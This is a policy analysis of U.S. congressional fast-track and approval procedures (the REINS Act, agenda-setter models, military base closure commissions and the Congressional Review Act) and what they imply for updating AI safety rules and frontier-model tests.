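The table shows how much support a rule needs under each default if every member votes. It leaves out the vice-president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

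| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | Support the rule needs if the president favours it | Support the rule needs if the president opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular order | The present rule stays | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| Fast-track resolution of approval | The present rule stays | 51 senators and 218 representatives | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
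| Fast-track resolution of disapproval | The new rule takes effect | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
| Automatic expiry, with a fast-track vote on renewal | The present rule ends | 51 senators and 218 representatives, to renew it | 67 senators and 290 representatives, to renew it |

A rule's supporters need nine fewer Senate votes under a fast-track resolution of approval than under regular order. With a resolution of disapproval, they need another 17 fewer, and they need enough votes in only one chamber. If the president opposes the rule, the fast track alone does not reduce the number of votes they need.

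On Hashim's provisional count, Republicans might hold 44 Senate seats in the incoming Congress in 2027. If the Trump administration relaxed an AI safety rule under a disapproval procedure, those 44 senators could protect the change against Democratic majorities in both chambers. Under an approval procedure, the administration would need Democratic votes. A stricter rule from an official willing to defy the president would also have a better chance under disapproval, because a majority in either chamber could save it, whereas under approval it would need two-thirds of both.

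Updates are easiest to adopt when they take effect if the legislature does not act, but this default also leaves them most exposed to lawsuits. A change adopted this way is still a delegated rule, open to legal challenges that a statute mostly avoids.

When a provision expires automatically, those who want to keep it have to act. If a testing requirement expires, developers are free of it until its supporters win a new vote. If an exemption from testing expires instead, the companies that benefit from it have to ask for more time.

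### The REINS Act

Republicans have proposed requiring Congress to approve every major federal rule. The U.S. Senate's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025*, or REINS Act, would block any such rule that Congress didn't approve within 70 days of session. A rule counts as major if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, raise costs substantially for an industry, or do significant harm to competition or innovation, among other things. A rule requiring a demanding test for frontier models would probably qualify.

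The bill's timetable is well designed. The majority leader of each chamber introduces the resolution within three days, and committees can hold it for no more than 15 days of session. Debate lasts no more than two hours in the Senate and one in the House. If a chamber has not voted by the last day, it must vote then, which fixes the gap that Beth identified in the trade procedure. If a majority in each chamber supported a new AI test, an agency could get it through Congress faster than a president can get a trade agreement through.

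The obstacle is the default, under which a major rule has no legal force until Congress approves it. Either chamber could block a rule by voting it down, so each would regain much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. This version is constitutional because of that default. Supporters regard the approval requirement as the point of the bill because, according to its statement of purpose, Congress has "excessively delegated" its duties, and voting on rules would make members answer for them. Just Security's *Why the REINS Act’s Approach to Regulatory Reform Is So Problematic* instead describes the bills as a push to restrict the government's power to regulate business and protect public safety.

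The bill's details support the critics. It exempts "deregulatory actions" from the approval requirement, so an agency could relax a rule without a vote but would need one to make it stricter. The definition is oddly broad, covering the "repeal, replacement, or modification" of an existing rule, which could include a modification that tightens it. But the White House budget office would set the standards for what qualifies, so a president could largely decide which changes need a vote.

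Approved rules would expire after ten years unless Congress extended them, and existing major rules would gradually need approval too. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into effect for 90 calendar days. Congress would have 70 days of session to vote, which usually take longer than that, so an urgent AI safety rule could lapse before Congress had to vote on it. Under the bill, a resolution of approval gives the agency no new authority and does not block any legal challenge to the rule, so an agency that won a majority in Congress would still face the lawsuits that a statute avoids. An AI procedure that uses approval should give the approved thresholds the force of statute.

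The REINS Act has made little progress through the ordinary legislative process. Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, lists no action on the House bill since it was introduced and referred to committees on 3 January 2025. Representative Kat Cammack, its sponsor, said that a small group of Republicans spent about eight months looking for ways to add it to that year's budget bill, according to E&E News' *Republicans use reconciliation to target agency rulemaking*. Budget bills have their own fast track, which limits Senate debate but also restricts what the bills can contain. The final budget law did not include the REINS provision.

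### The power to propose

A ban on amendments can greatly benefit whoever writes the proposal. In the standard model, set out in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), one person or body, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Legislators then choose between it and the present rule, and each votes for whichever is closer to what they want.

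Suppose strictness is measured from 0 to 10 and the median legislator wants a rule at 5. Half the other legislators want a stricter rule than that and half want a weaker one, so a proposal passes if the median legislator prefers it to the present rule. If the present rule is at 2, the median legislator dislikes 2 and 8 equally, since both are three points away, and prefers anything in between. An agenda setter who wants the strictest possible rule can therefore propose one at 8, or just below, and win. The new rule is then about as far from what the median legislator wants as the old one was, but too strict instead of too weak.

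Likewise, if the present rule is at 8, an agenda setter who wants weak rules can win one as low as 2. In general, if the present rule is at Q and the median is at M, the agenda setter can win any rule between Q and 2M − Q.

| Present rule | Proposals that can win | Result if the proposer wants 10 | Result if the proposer wants 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 2 (no change) |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 (no change) |
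| 5 | Only 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 8 (no change) | 2 |

An agenda setter gains most when the present rule is bad, because the median legislator will then accept a wider range of proposals to replace it. Lupia (2004), a political scientist, draws this lesson in teaching slides and adds that legislators do better when the agenda setter's aims are close to their own. Both lessons apply to AI safety, where rules date quickly and drift away from what most legislators want. The longer Congress waits between updates, the more the agenda setter can demand. Frequent small updates would keep the range of acceptable proposals narrow.

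The model can also be used to compare procedures roughly. Suppose the present rule is at 2, the proposer wants 10, and the 100 senators are spread evenly along the scale. If senators can amend the proposal, a majority will move it to 5. If they can only vote yes or no on a resolution of approval, and the president favours the change, the proposer can get 8. With a resolution of disapproval and the same president, the proposer can get 10, because the 40 senators above 6 prefer 10 to 2, and 34 are enough to sustain a veto. With a resolution of approval and a president who opposes the change, the proposer needs 67 senators to override a veto and can get no more than about 4.6.

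These results range from 4.6 to 10, and none of them depends on how many days the committee had or how long the debate lasted. The guarantee of a vote matters, because without one the rule may stay at 2. But once Congress has promised a vote, the choice of proposer and default affects the content of the rule much more than the speed of the vote does. It is therefore more useful for a drafter to work on choosing who makes the proposal than on negotiating the timetable.

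The precise figures shouldn't be taken literally. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Real agenda setters don't know exactly where the median legislator stands, so a cautious one will ask for less than the maximum. Legislators may reject a tolerable proposal in the hope of a better one later. They may also misjudge how strict a technical test is, which could help a proposer who understands it better.

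The model also assumes a single proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, analyse an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. They find that the agenda setter always ends up with its preferred outcome, whatever the original default, even though the voters foresee the later proposals. The result requires that the agenda setter can always find another change that it and some majority both prefer. That condition fails on a single scale of strictness, because once the rule reaches 8, no majority will move it closer to 10. But a package of thresholds, tests, exemptions and starting dates offers many more combinations, so the agenda setter can win over a different majority each time.

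That is a reason to limit how often the proposer can use the fast track, as well as what the proposal can contain. The REINS Act includes such a limit. If Congress fails to approve a rule in time, neither chamber can consider another resolution on the same rule until the next Congress. That could mean a wait of up to two years, which would be too long for AI safety rules if members rejected a proposal over a mistake that could be fixed in a week. A drafter could allow one corrected proposal within a month and then close the fast track until the next scheduled update.

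## Adding a commission: base closures and the commissions that failed

When members of Congress cannot amend a proposal, much depends on who writes it. An agency will probably propose what the president wants, and a congressional committee may propose nothing. Congress has sometimes used an independent commission instead, and this has worked best for closing military bases. Commissions recommended closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and all five lists took effect, although Congress had prevented major closures in the decade before 1988.

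### The deadlock over military bases

Brito (2010) writes in *Running for Cover* that the United States plainly had too many military bases, but each had a local defender in Congress. Members also did not trust the Pentagon to choose which bases to close. Smith and Preble (2018) write in *Another BRAC Now* that presidents and Pentagon officials sometimes threatened to close a base to pressure its representative. In 1977 Congress passed a law requiring lengthy studies before any major closure. Opponents could challenge the studies in court, and the Pentagon closed no major base for 11 years.

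In 1988 Congress let a commission appointed by the Secretary of Defense draw up a list. The list took effect, but critics complained of partisanship in the choice of bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. A 1990 law therefore had the president nominate the members of later commissions, with the Senate's consent. That law, with amendments, governed the other four rounds of Base Realignment and Closure, usually shortened to BRAC. (A realignment moves units or work from one base to another.)

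### From the criteria to the 45-day deadline

Each round under the 1990 law began with published criteria. Congress wrote the 2005 criteria into the statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) reproduces them. Four criteria for "military value" came first, including the condition of a base's land and buildings and its ability to take in extra forces in an emergency. Savings, the local economy and the environment ranked lower. The Pentagon also had to follow a 20-year plan for the size and structure of the armed forces.

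The armed services then collected data on their bases and certified that it was accurate, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the process. The Secretary of Defense sent a list to the commission, which held public hearings, visited bases and typically deliberated for four months. The commission could remove, change or add items only if it found that the Secretary had departed substantially from the criteria or the force plan. In 2005, adding a base required votes from seven of the nine commissioners.

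The president had to accept the commission's list as a whole or send it back for revision. If the president missed the deadline for forwarding a list to Congress, the round ended without any closures.

Congress then had 45 days, not counting longer recesses, to enact a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) sets out the rules. A member had to introduce the resolution within 10 days, using the statute's wording. The armed services committee in each chamber lost control of it 20 days after the president submitted the list. Any member could then move to take it up, and could repeat the motion if it failed. Debate lasted no more than two hours and members could not offer amendments, though each chamber could change these rules for itself.

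The trade procedure's timetable helps supporters of an agreement pass it. The base closure timetable helped opponents by guaranteeing them a chance to be heard, but the bases closed unless Congress enacted a disapproval. The president had just approved the list and would probably veto a disapproval, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers. They never came close to a simple majority in either.

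| Round | Vote to disapprove the list | Commission's cost estimate | Spent by September 2020 | Reported savings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, 43–381 | $6.9 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 1991 | House, 60–364 | $4.1 billion | $7.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1993 | Senate, 12–83 | $7.4 billion | $8.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1995 | House, 75–343 | $3.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
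| 2005 | House, 85–324 | $21.0 billion | $35.9 billion | $4.0 billion |

The commissions changed the Pentagon's lists. Of 190 recommendations, the BRAC Commission (2005) approved 119 unchanged and 45 with amendments, rejected 13 and significantly modified 13. That is an approval rate of 86%, but the commission was tougher on major closures, which communities feared most. It approved 21 of 33, according to another Congressional Research Service report, *Military Base Closures*. In 1991 the Pentagon proposed 43 closures and 28 realignments, and the commission recommended 34 closures and 48 realignments, according to GAO.

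The 1991 list included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Representative Thomas Foglietta of Philadelphia sponsored the resolution of disapproval that the House rejected. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania sponsored one in the Senate, which never voted on it, and sued to stop the closure. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review the closure, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president and the 1990 law left the decision to the president's discretion. An AI statute could similarly require the president's approval for a commission's package, which might prevent some of the lawsuits that delay agency rules. Companies could still raise constitutional objections, and they could probably contest a rule when the government tried to enforce it against them.

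### Why Congress let the lists stand

The four rounds up to 1995 closed 97 of 495 major domestic bases, an average of about 24 per round. Once a commission published its list, most members of Congress could see that their own bases were safe, and they had little reason to reject the list because a new one might include those bases. If members had been able to amend the list, each could have asked to save one base in return for helping others save theirs, until few closures remained.

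The default also spared members from ever having to vote to close a particular base, which is how Brito, in *The BRAC Model for Spending Reform*, explains the process's success. Members on the losing side could still introduce a resolution, make speeches and tell voters that they had fought. Robyn, who oversaw military bases in the Obama administration, says in *Speaker McCarthy, we need a BRAC commission* that Congress designed the process to provide this political cover. Kenneth Mayer, writing for the Cato Institute in 1999, observed that the process's checks made a list almost impossible to stop.

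But political cover is useful only to members who privately accept the result. In the early rounds they largely did, because the Cold War was ending and the armed forces were shrinking. Congress had already agreed that some bases should close, and the commissions had to decide which ones.

The commissions achieved much less when they faced disputes over policy. The Army, Navy and Air Force each ran their own depots for repairing equipment, and a Pentagon study had found 25% to 50% more capacity than they needed. According to GAO's *Military Bases* (1997), the Pentagon's leadership told the services to plan a joint system for the 1993 round, but this produced no recommendations. In 1995 the leadership set up joint groups to study depots, laboratories, test centres, pilot training and hospitals. The groups found plenty of spare capacity, but the services disagreed about how to compare their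 facilities and closed few of them. Officials told GAO that the Secretary of Defense should have decided in advance which service would be responsible for which work.

### What the closures cost and saved

GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) shows that the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by September 2020, compared with the commissions' estimates of $43 billion. The overrun of about $6 billion in the first four rounds is misleading because those estimates left out environmental cleanup, which the Pentagon would have had to do even if the bases had stayed open. It later spent almost $13 billion on cleaning up and looking after the sites.

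The Pentagon puts the savings from all five rounds at $12 billion a year. GAO considers that figure outdated, and the Pentagon no longer has complete records of the calculation. Even at half that figure, the savings would cover the $64.5 billion in about 11 years. GAO's *Military Base Closures* reports an estimated $28.9 billion in net savings from the first four rounds through 2003.

The 2005 round went worse. According to GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012), implementation costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, an increase of 67%, or 53% after adjusting for inflation. The expected net benefit over 20 years fell by 72%, from $35.6 billion to $9.9 billion, and annual savings fell from $4.2 billion to $3.8 billion. Fourteen of the 182 recommendations accounted for 72% of the cost increase, mostly because the Pentagon added buildings after the work began. For example,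 the cost of moving the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency rose from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion.

The Pentagon used this round to reorganise the armed forces as well as to save money, and the statute ranked military value above cost. The commission approved 30 recommendations that it expected to cost more than they saved over 20 years. By 2012, GAO put the number at 75. A senior Pentagon official later said that the procedure had made it harder for Congress to oversee the costs, and that the department had deliberately used it to pay for new facilities. An AI commission would also give most weight to whatever its statute ranked first. If the criteria put safety above the cost of compliance, Congress should expect some expensive tests, and it should require the commission to check its estimates before the next update.

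### No new round since 2005

Congress had become wary of the process even before the 2005 round. In 1995 the commission voted to close Air Force depots in Texas and California. The Clinton administration tried to keep the jobs by having private contractors do the work at the same sites. Republicans accused President Clinton of bending the rules to win votes in two large states, and Congress did not authorise another round until 2001.

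The Pentagon requested another round of base closures in each of its budgets for 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time (Tilghman, 2025, *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*). As of May 2025, the Pentagon had not asked again. Many observers blame the cost of the 2005 round. The armed forces had also stopped shrinking, and members of Congress no longer agreed that there was a large surplus to remove. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that 22% of its infrastructure was excess, but GAO found the method too inaccurate to support the figure. A 2020 Pentagon report found that the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little space.

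The 2020 report also explained why surplus space is hard to measure. Suppose a base has 14 battalion headquarters buildings, each 20% larger than necessary. The extra space adds up to almost three more headquarters, but the base cannot take another battalion because no single building has room for a second headquarters. A commission can settle such questions if members want an answer, but it has more trouble when they doubt that anything needs closing.

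### Commissions that failed

Butler and Higashi (2018) note in *Redesigning the Budget Process* that legislators often turn to commissions for contentious and complex problems. The table compares the 2005 base closure commission with three later attempts to control federal spending.

| Body | Members | Vote promised by law | If Congress did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure commission, 2005 | Nine presidential appointees, six of them suggested by congressional leaders | On rejecting the whole list | The closures went ahead |
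| Fiscal commission, 2010 | Twelve members of Congress and six presidential appointees | None | Nothing changed |
| Joint deficit committee, 2011 | Twelve members of Congress, six from each party | On the committee's plan, without amendments | Automatic spending cuts of about $1.2 trillion |
| Medicare payment board, created in 2010 | Fifteen presidential appointees, confirmed by the Senate | Limited debate on the board's plan, with any substitute having to save as much | The board's savings took effect |

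President Obama created the fiscal commission, usually known as Simpson-Bowles after its two chairmen, by executive order. The Senate had just rejected a stronger version that would have required Congress to vote on the commission's plan. The vote was 53 to 46 in favor, short of the 60 needed, and several Republican senators who had sponsored the idea voted against it.

The plan would have cut deficits by about $4 trillion through spending cuts and higher taxes. Eleven of the 18 commissioners supported it, but the commission's rules required 14 for a formal recommendation, and congressional leaders had promised a vote only if it reached that number. A guaranteed vote would probably not have saved the plan. In 2012, House members forced a vote on a budget modelled on it, which lost by 382 to 38.

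The joint deficit committee had the procedural advantages that the fiscal commission lacked. Any seven of its 12 members could send Congress a plan, which would have received a vote within weeks and needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Failure would trigger automatic cuts to defence and domestic programmes, which were meant to make both parties prefer a deal. But most Republicans would not accept higher taxes, and most Democrats would not accept large cuts to benefits without them. Each party preferred the automatic cuts to the other's terms. The committee gave up in November 2011 without sending Congress a plan, so Congress never used the fast track. Congress postponed the cuts to March 2013 and then softened them in a series of budget deals.

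Of the three, the Medicare payment board came closest to the base closure model. If officials forecast that spending per patient in Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings. These would take effect unless Congress replaced them with equal savings. The law barred the board from rationing care or raising patients' premiums, so the board would mostly have cut payments to hospitals, doctors and drug companies.

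But many Republicans opposed the board from the start as part of Obama's health reform, and health-care providers across the country feared its cuts. No president nominated anyone to it. If the board made no proposal, the law required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to write one, but the forecasts stayed low enough that neither had to act. The House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board in November 2017, and Congress did so in a budget law the following February.

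The Medicare board's history shows that a strong default cannot protect a body that lacks political support. Its opponents had almost eight years to build a majority against it, and it cut no payments in that time. Members of Congress with bases on a closure list had only 45 days to stop the list and were badly outnumbered.

### A commission for AI

In June 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed a 20-member National AI Commission. Each party would have chosen half the members, from computer science, industry, labour, civil society and government. In three reports over about two years, the commission would have reviewed how the government regulated AI and recommended any new rules or agencies it thought necessary. The bill never left committee. Even if it had passed, Congress could have ignored every recommendation, since the bill did not provide for a vote on any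 of them.

Commissions that can only advise sometimes get their proposals into law. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks, had no fast track either. Four of its members were sitting legislators, who helped put more than 20 of its recommendations into the annual defence bill at the end of 2020. This works for proposals that few people strongly oppose. A stricter test for frontier models would attract more opposition, and any powerful committee member could keep it out of the bill.

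### Whether AI safety rules meet the same conditions

The base closure commissions all worked in a direction Congress had chosen. AI safety rules may need tightening in one year and relaxing in another, and members disagree about which is more urgent. A first AI safety statute would reflect some agreement, but a goal such as "protect the public from dangerous AI" would leave a commission to repeat the members' argument. Congress could give it a narrower task, such as finding tests that still distinguish models that can take over a well-defended network from those that can't. Based on the AI Security Institute's results, a commission with that task could have dropped The Last Ones in 2026 without agreeing on how worried to be about AI.

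A base closure hurts one community, and most members of Congress represent other places, but a stricter test would affect all the frontier developers at once, and they can lobby and donate to campaigns in every state. They might not unite against it, since a company that already runs the test would pay little and might want its rivals to have the same expense. If a commission relaxes the test, the companies save money while the public takes on a risk that nobody may notice until something goes wrong. Few voters would press their representative to object, because no town loses its main employer.

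That makes political cover more troubling for AI than it was for bases. Cover helped members accept base closures that most of them thought necessary. In an AI procedure with the same default, a weaker safety rule could take effect without the public vote that makes a fast track attractive.

A package would also be harder to assemble. The 2005 base closure list had 182 recommendations, so that commission could spread the losses widely. An update to two thresholds and a test would give an AI commission few parts to trade. It could offer something to both sides by combining a stricter test for the strongest models with a higher compute threshold that frees older ones. If it added unrelated items to win votes, members would have to accept or reject more provisions that they had not had time to understand.

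Experts can settle part of the dispute by measuring whether a model takes over a test network, how much the test costs and whether a cheaper one gives the same result. To make this evidence credible, a commission could follow the base closure process, which published the criteria first, required someone to certify the data and had an outside body audit it. For AI, much of the data would come from the companies, so the auditors would need access to their models. But experts cannot say how much risk is worth accepting in return for cheaper or faster development. When a dispute over tests is really about how much risk to accept, a commission would probably do no better than the one that faced the armed services' depots.

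The official part of a base closure round took about six months, but GAO found that the whole decision, including preparation, took 18 months to two years. An AI commission working at that pace would recommend tests long after developers had replaced the models it had studied. It would need permanent staff, which the base closure commissions lost when their authority expired in 1995. The Medicare board sat empty, so the statute should also name someone else to write the proposal if a president leaves the commission's seats vacant.

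Supporters of an AI commission can answer that updating a statute is a much smaller job than fixing the federal budget. Members of Congress have neither the time nor the training to compare cyber tests, and public hearings and audited evidence would give them a reason to trust a proposal they cannot amend. They would also agree to the process before knowing its results, as members did in 1990 when they accepted base closures without knowing whose bases would be on the list.

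Senators in 1990, however, could not tell whether the base-closure commission would close a base at home, while senators in 2027 will already know whether they generally want stricter rules for AI companies. Both parties would therefore try to appoint commissioners who share their views, and an AI commission could deadlock, as the joint deficit committee did. If it did produce strict rules, opponents might abolish the commission, as happened to the Medicare board.

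The base closure commissions also depended on the Pentagon, which wanted to close bases, had the staff to study them and wrote the first draft of every list after 1988. The commissions mainly corrected those drafts. The Commerce Department would be the natural choice to draft an AI update, but it may not want one. An AI commission would therefore need the power and staff to write its own proposal if the department missed a deadline, which none of the four later base closure commissions had to do.

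On balance, a commission is a reasonable choice for revising thresholds and tests when the statute has already settled their purpose, but a poor one for deciding whether developers should need a licence or how much risk the public should bear. A drafter could check in advance which kind of task the statute sets by giving the draft criteria and the same test results to two groups of specialists, one chosen by each party, and asking each group to propose a threshold and a test. If their answers are close, a commission could probably agree on a proposal. If they differ as much as the parties do, Congress needs to make the criteria more specific before handing the work to a commission.

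## Fast repeal in practice: the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created the fast track that Congress has used most on regulations. After an agency issues a rule, Congress can vote to cancel it, so the process needs no commission to draft proposals. Congress had cancelled 42 rules this way by the end of 2025. The act covers almost every rule a federal agency issues, so Congress could use it against an AI safety rule from the Commerce Department as soon as the rule was issued.

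### From submission to repeal

An agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to GAO, Congress's auditor, before the rule takes effect. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that "rule" here includes policy documents and guidance as well as formal regulations. The term excludes decisions about a particular party, such as an order addressed to one company, and rules on an agency's internal management and organisation.

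For 60 legislative days after Congress receives a rule, usually a period of several months, a resolution of disapproval has a fast track in the Senate. If a committee has held the resolution for 20 calendar days, 30 senators can petition to remove it from the committee. Opponents cannot filibuster the motion to take it up, debate lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority can pass it. The act gives the House no special procedure, but the House majority rarely needs one.

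The statute also fixes the text of the resolution, a single sentence with blanks for the agency and the rule, so members cannot use it to strike one section of the rule, change a number or say what they would have preferred. If the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it in a later law.

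The act matters most when the presidency changes hands. Under a carry-over provision, if Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the full period restarts on the 15th day of the next session. A new Congress can therefore cancel the previous administration's last rules, with a new president ready to sign. In 2024 this applied to rules from 16 August onward, more than five months before President Biden left office.

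### Forty-two repeals, and more in 2026

| Period | Rules repealed | Signed by | Where the rules came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton administration |
| 2017–18 | 16 | Trump | 15 from the Obama years, one from a consumer agency in 2017 |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | First Trump administration |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden administration |

Republican presidents signed 39 of the 42 resolutions that repealed rules. Presidents have vetoed another 17, none of which repealed a rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Biden vetoed every resolution against his own administration's rules that reached him, including some that passed with the help of moderate Democrats, according to Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026).

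Congress kept using the act in 2026. By April both chambers had voted to cancel a Biden-era ban on new mining in Minnesota's Superior National Forest, near the Boundary Waters wilderness. The ban was more than three years old. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) expected President Trump to sign the resolution.

On 3 December the Senate voted to overturn two decisions that let California limit pollution at its ports. One allowed a rule that makes ships at berth plug into electric power or capture their exhaust, and the other covered tugboats and other harbour craft. The resolution on ships passed by 51 votes to 46, with every Democrat who voted and two Republicans against it, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). The harbour craft resolution passed by 50 to 39. gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California’s Controversial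 Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026) reports that both had already cleared the House and were awaiting Trump's signature on 7 December. Neither got the 60 votes that opponents could have demanded under regular order.

Republicans argued that the ship rule raises costs for consumers and relies on immature technology. Stone (2026), in *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, cites the state's estimate that the ships covered since 2014 have cut their smog-forming emissions by 80%. The two claims are partly about different ships, because California had recently extended the rule to tankers and vehicle carriers, for which the technology is newer. Members who thought the older requirements sensible but the extension premature could not vote to repeal only the extension.

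### How Congress widened the act in 2025

*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, by Jones and Revesz in The Regulatory Review, gives the most detailed count of the 22 repeals that year. Thirteen followed the usual route, with the new Congress cancelling rules that the Biden administration had submitted in its last months. The other nine came by new routes. Eighteen of the repeals concerned the environment, with six each from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Bureau of Land Management, four from the Energy Department, and one each from the National Park Service and the bureau in charge of offshore energy.

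Three of the nine unusual repeals concerned California's vehicle standards. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits than the federal government if the EPA grants a waiver. The Biden administration granted one waiver in 2023 and two in January 2025, including one for a plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. It did not send them to Congress, because the EPA had always treated a waiver as a decision on one state's request. GAO had agreed in 2023 that waivers were not rules under the Congressional Review Act.

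In February 2025 the new leadership of the EPA sent the three waivers to Congress anyway. Three senators asked GAO for another opinion, and GAO repeated its view. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who gives non-binding advice on the chamber's procedures, relied on GAO's work and concluded that the fast track did not apply. In May Senate Republicans passed all three resolutions by simple majority anyway, and Trump then signed them. John Thune, the majority leader, had recognised earlier in the year that overruling the parliamentarian would weaken the filibuster, according to Jones and Revesz.

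Fifty-one senators were able to get round the act's definition of a "rule", which had seemed a firm limit. Anyone drafting a narrow definition of the measures that qualify for an AI fast track should expect the same pressure. If Congress blocked state AI safety laws but let a federal agency grant exceptions, a later majority could also use the California waiver precedent to cancel those exceptions.

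The other six repeals concerned land-use plans, which set out where companies may mine, drill or graze cattle on federal land. The Interior Department had never regarded such plans as rules and had not sent them to Congress, so the 60-day clock had not started. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the plans were rules. This time GAO said they were, and Congress treated each opinion as the missing submission, which started the clock for plans dating back as far as 2022.

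Republicans had used this method once before, against a 2013 document from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Jones and Revesz see "no logical stopping point" to how far back Congress could use it, short of 1996, when Congress passed the act. They also warn that if the cancelled plans were rules, many other plans never properly took effect, which could cast legal doubt on the oil and gas leases based on them.

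With the Minnesota mining ban, Republicans were less patient. Representative Jared Huffman, a Democrat, objected that they were moving forward before GAO had ruled on whether the ban came under the act. Representative Pete Stauber, who sponsored the resolution, replied that no GAO ruling was needed because the Biden administration should have sent the ban to Congress.

That reply is partly right, since the statute requires agencies to submit their rules and many submit only part of what it covers. In April 2026 GAO reported that agencies often do not know when Congress has "received" a rule, and recommended that Congress consider clarifying the law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center advises agencies that want protection to submit guidance documents and similar actions too. An AI agency should do this from the start. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published testing guidance without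 sending it to Congress, the 60-day window for fast-track repeal would never close.

### A judge stops one shortcut

In June 2026 the EPA tried the waiver method again with four older decisions on cars, trucks and lawn equipment, one of them from 2009. California sued, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to restore the earlier position while the case continued. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Howell's finding that the agency had asked the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink". The EPA wanted to call the waivers rules when it wrote to Congress, but without accepting the legal consequences of that label. Howell also thought California likely to win, according to *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* (Mindock, 2026).

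The ruling is narrow because Howell acted against the EPA's reclassification of the waivers before Congress had voted. The act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it, and Hart-Curran finds that courts have generally read this to prevent challenges over whether agencies complied. Once Congress passes a resolution and the president signs it, opponents have mainly constitutional arguments left. Two federal appeals courts have agreed to hear such arguments but rejected them. In a pending constitutional challenge to the 2025 repeals, California argues that Congress in effect cancelled state law.

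The injunction did not stop the votes on ships and harbour craft. Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom said a court had already found the submission of those two decisions unlawful. But the order Shepardson describes covered the four vehicle and equipment waivers. California may win a similar argument about the port rules, but it would be making that argument after Congress has acted.

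### Why the act favours repeal

A resolution of disapproval under the act can only remove a rule. Congress can use one to eliminate an agency's test for dangerous AI models if it thinks the test is too strict, but not to order a stronger test if it thinks the current one is too weak. People who want less regulation can often accept removal as a final result, while people who want more usually need a replacement.

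The bar on similar rules adds to this advantage because a single vote has a lasting effect on what the agency can do. In 2001 Congress cancelled a workplace ergonomics standard meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work. The Labor Department has not issued another general ergonomics standard in the 25 years since, under presidents of both parties. The bar is probably not the only reason, since employers fought the standard hard and would have fought any replacement too. Still, an agency has good reason not to spend years on a rule that a court might void.

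Repeal also usually needs the president's signature, and presidents rarely sign repeals of their own administration's rules. Only one rule issued in 2017 was repealed that year, and it came from the consumer bureau, which an Obama appointee still ran. In practice, a party needs to control the House, the Senate and the presidency soon after its opponents have finished making rules. Republicans had that chance in 2001, 2017 and 2025 and Democrats had it in 2021, but Republicans have used it far more.

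The text of the act may not explain the whole imbalance. Republicans campaigned on cutting regulation, and in 2021 Democrats had a bare majority in the Senate and many other priorities. A party that wanted stricter rules might also have hesitated to use the act for fear that its bar on similar rules would complicate replacing the rule it cancelled.

Even in 2025, the act had less effect than the totals suggest. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the exposed period began. Jones and Revesz count more than 100 major rules issued during the exposed period without a court-ordered deadline, and Congress cancelled only two of them. Revesz has an interest in this finding because he ran the White House office that managed the timing, but some Republicans also acknowledged that few consequential rules were left to cancel.

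Five of the 13 conventional repeals in 2025 overturned rules that agencies had issued late in the term under court-ordered deadlines. Advocacy groups had sued successfully to get those rules, then lost them and perhaps the chance of similar ones later. An AI safety statute could accidentally create the same risk. If it required revised tests every October, the revision in a presidential election year would fall inside the exposed period. A March deadline would normally avoid that period, but a revision issued six months late would fall inside it.

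### Deleting a relaxation

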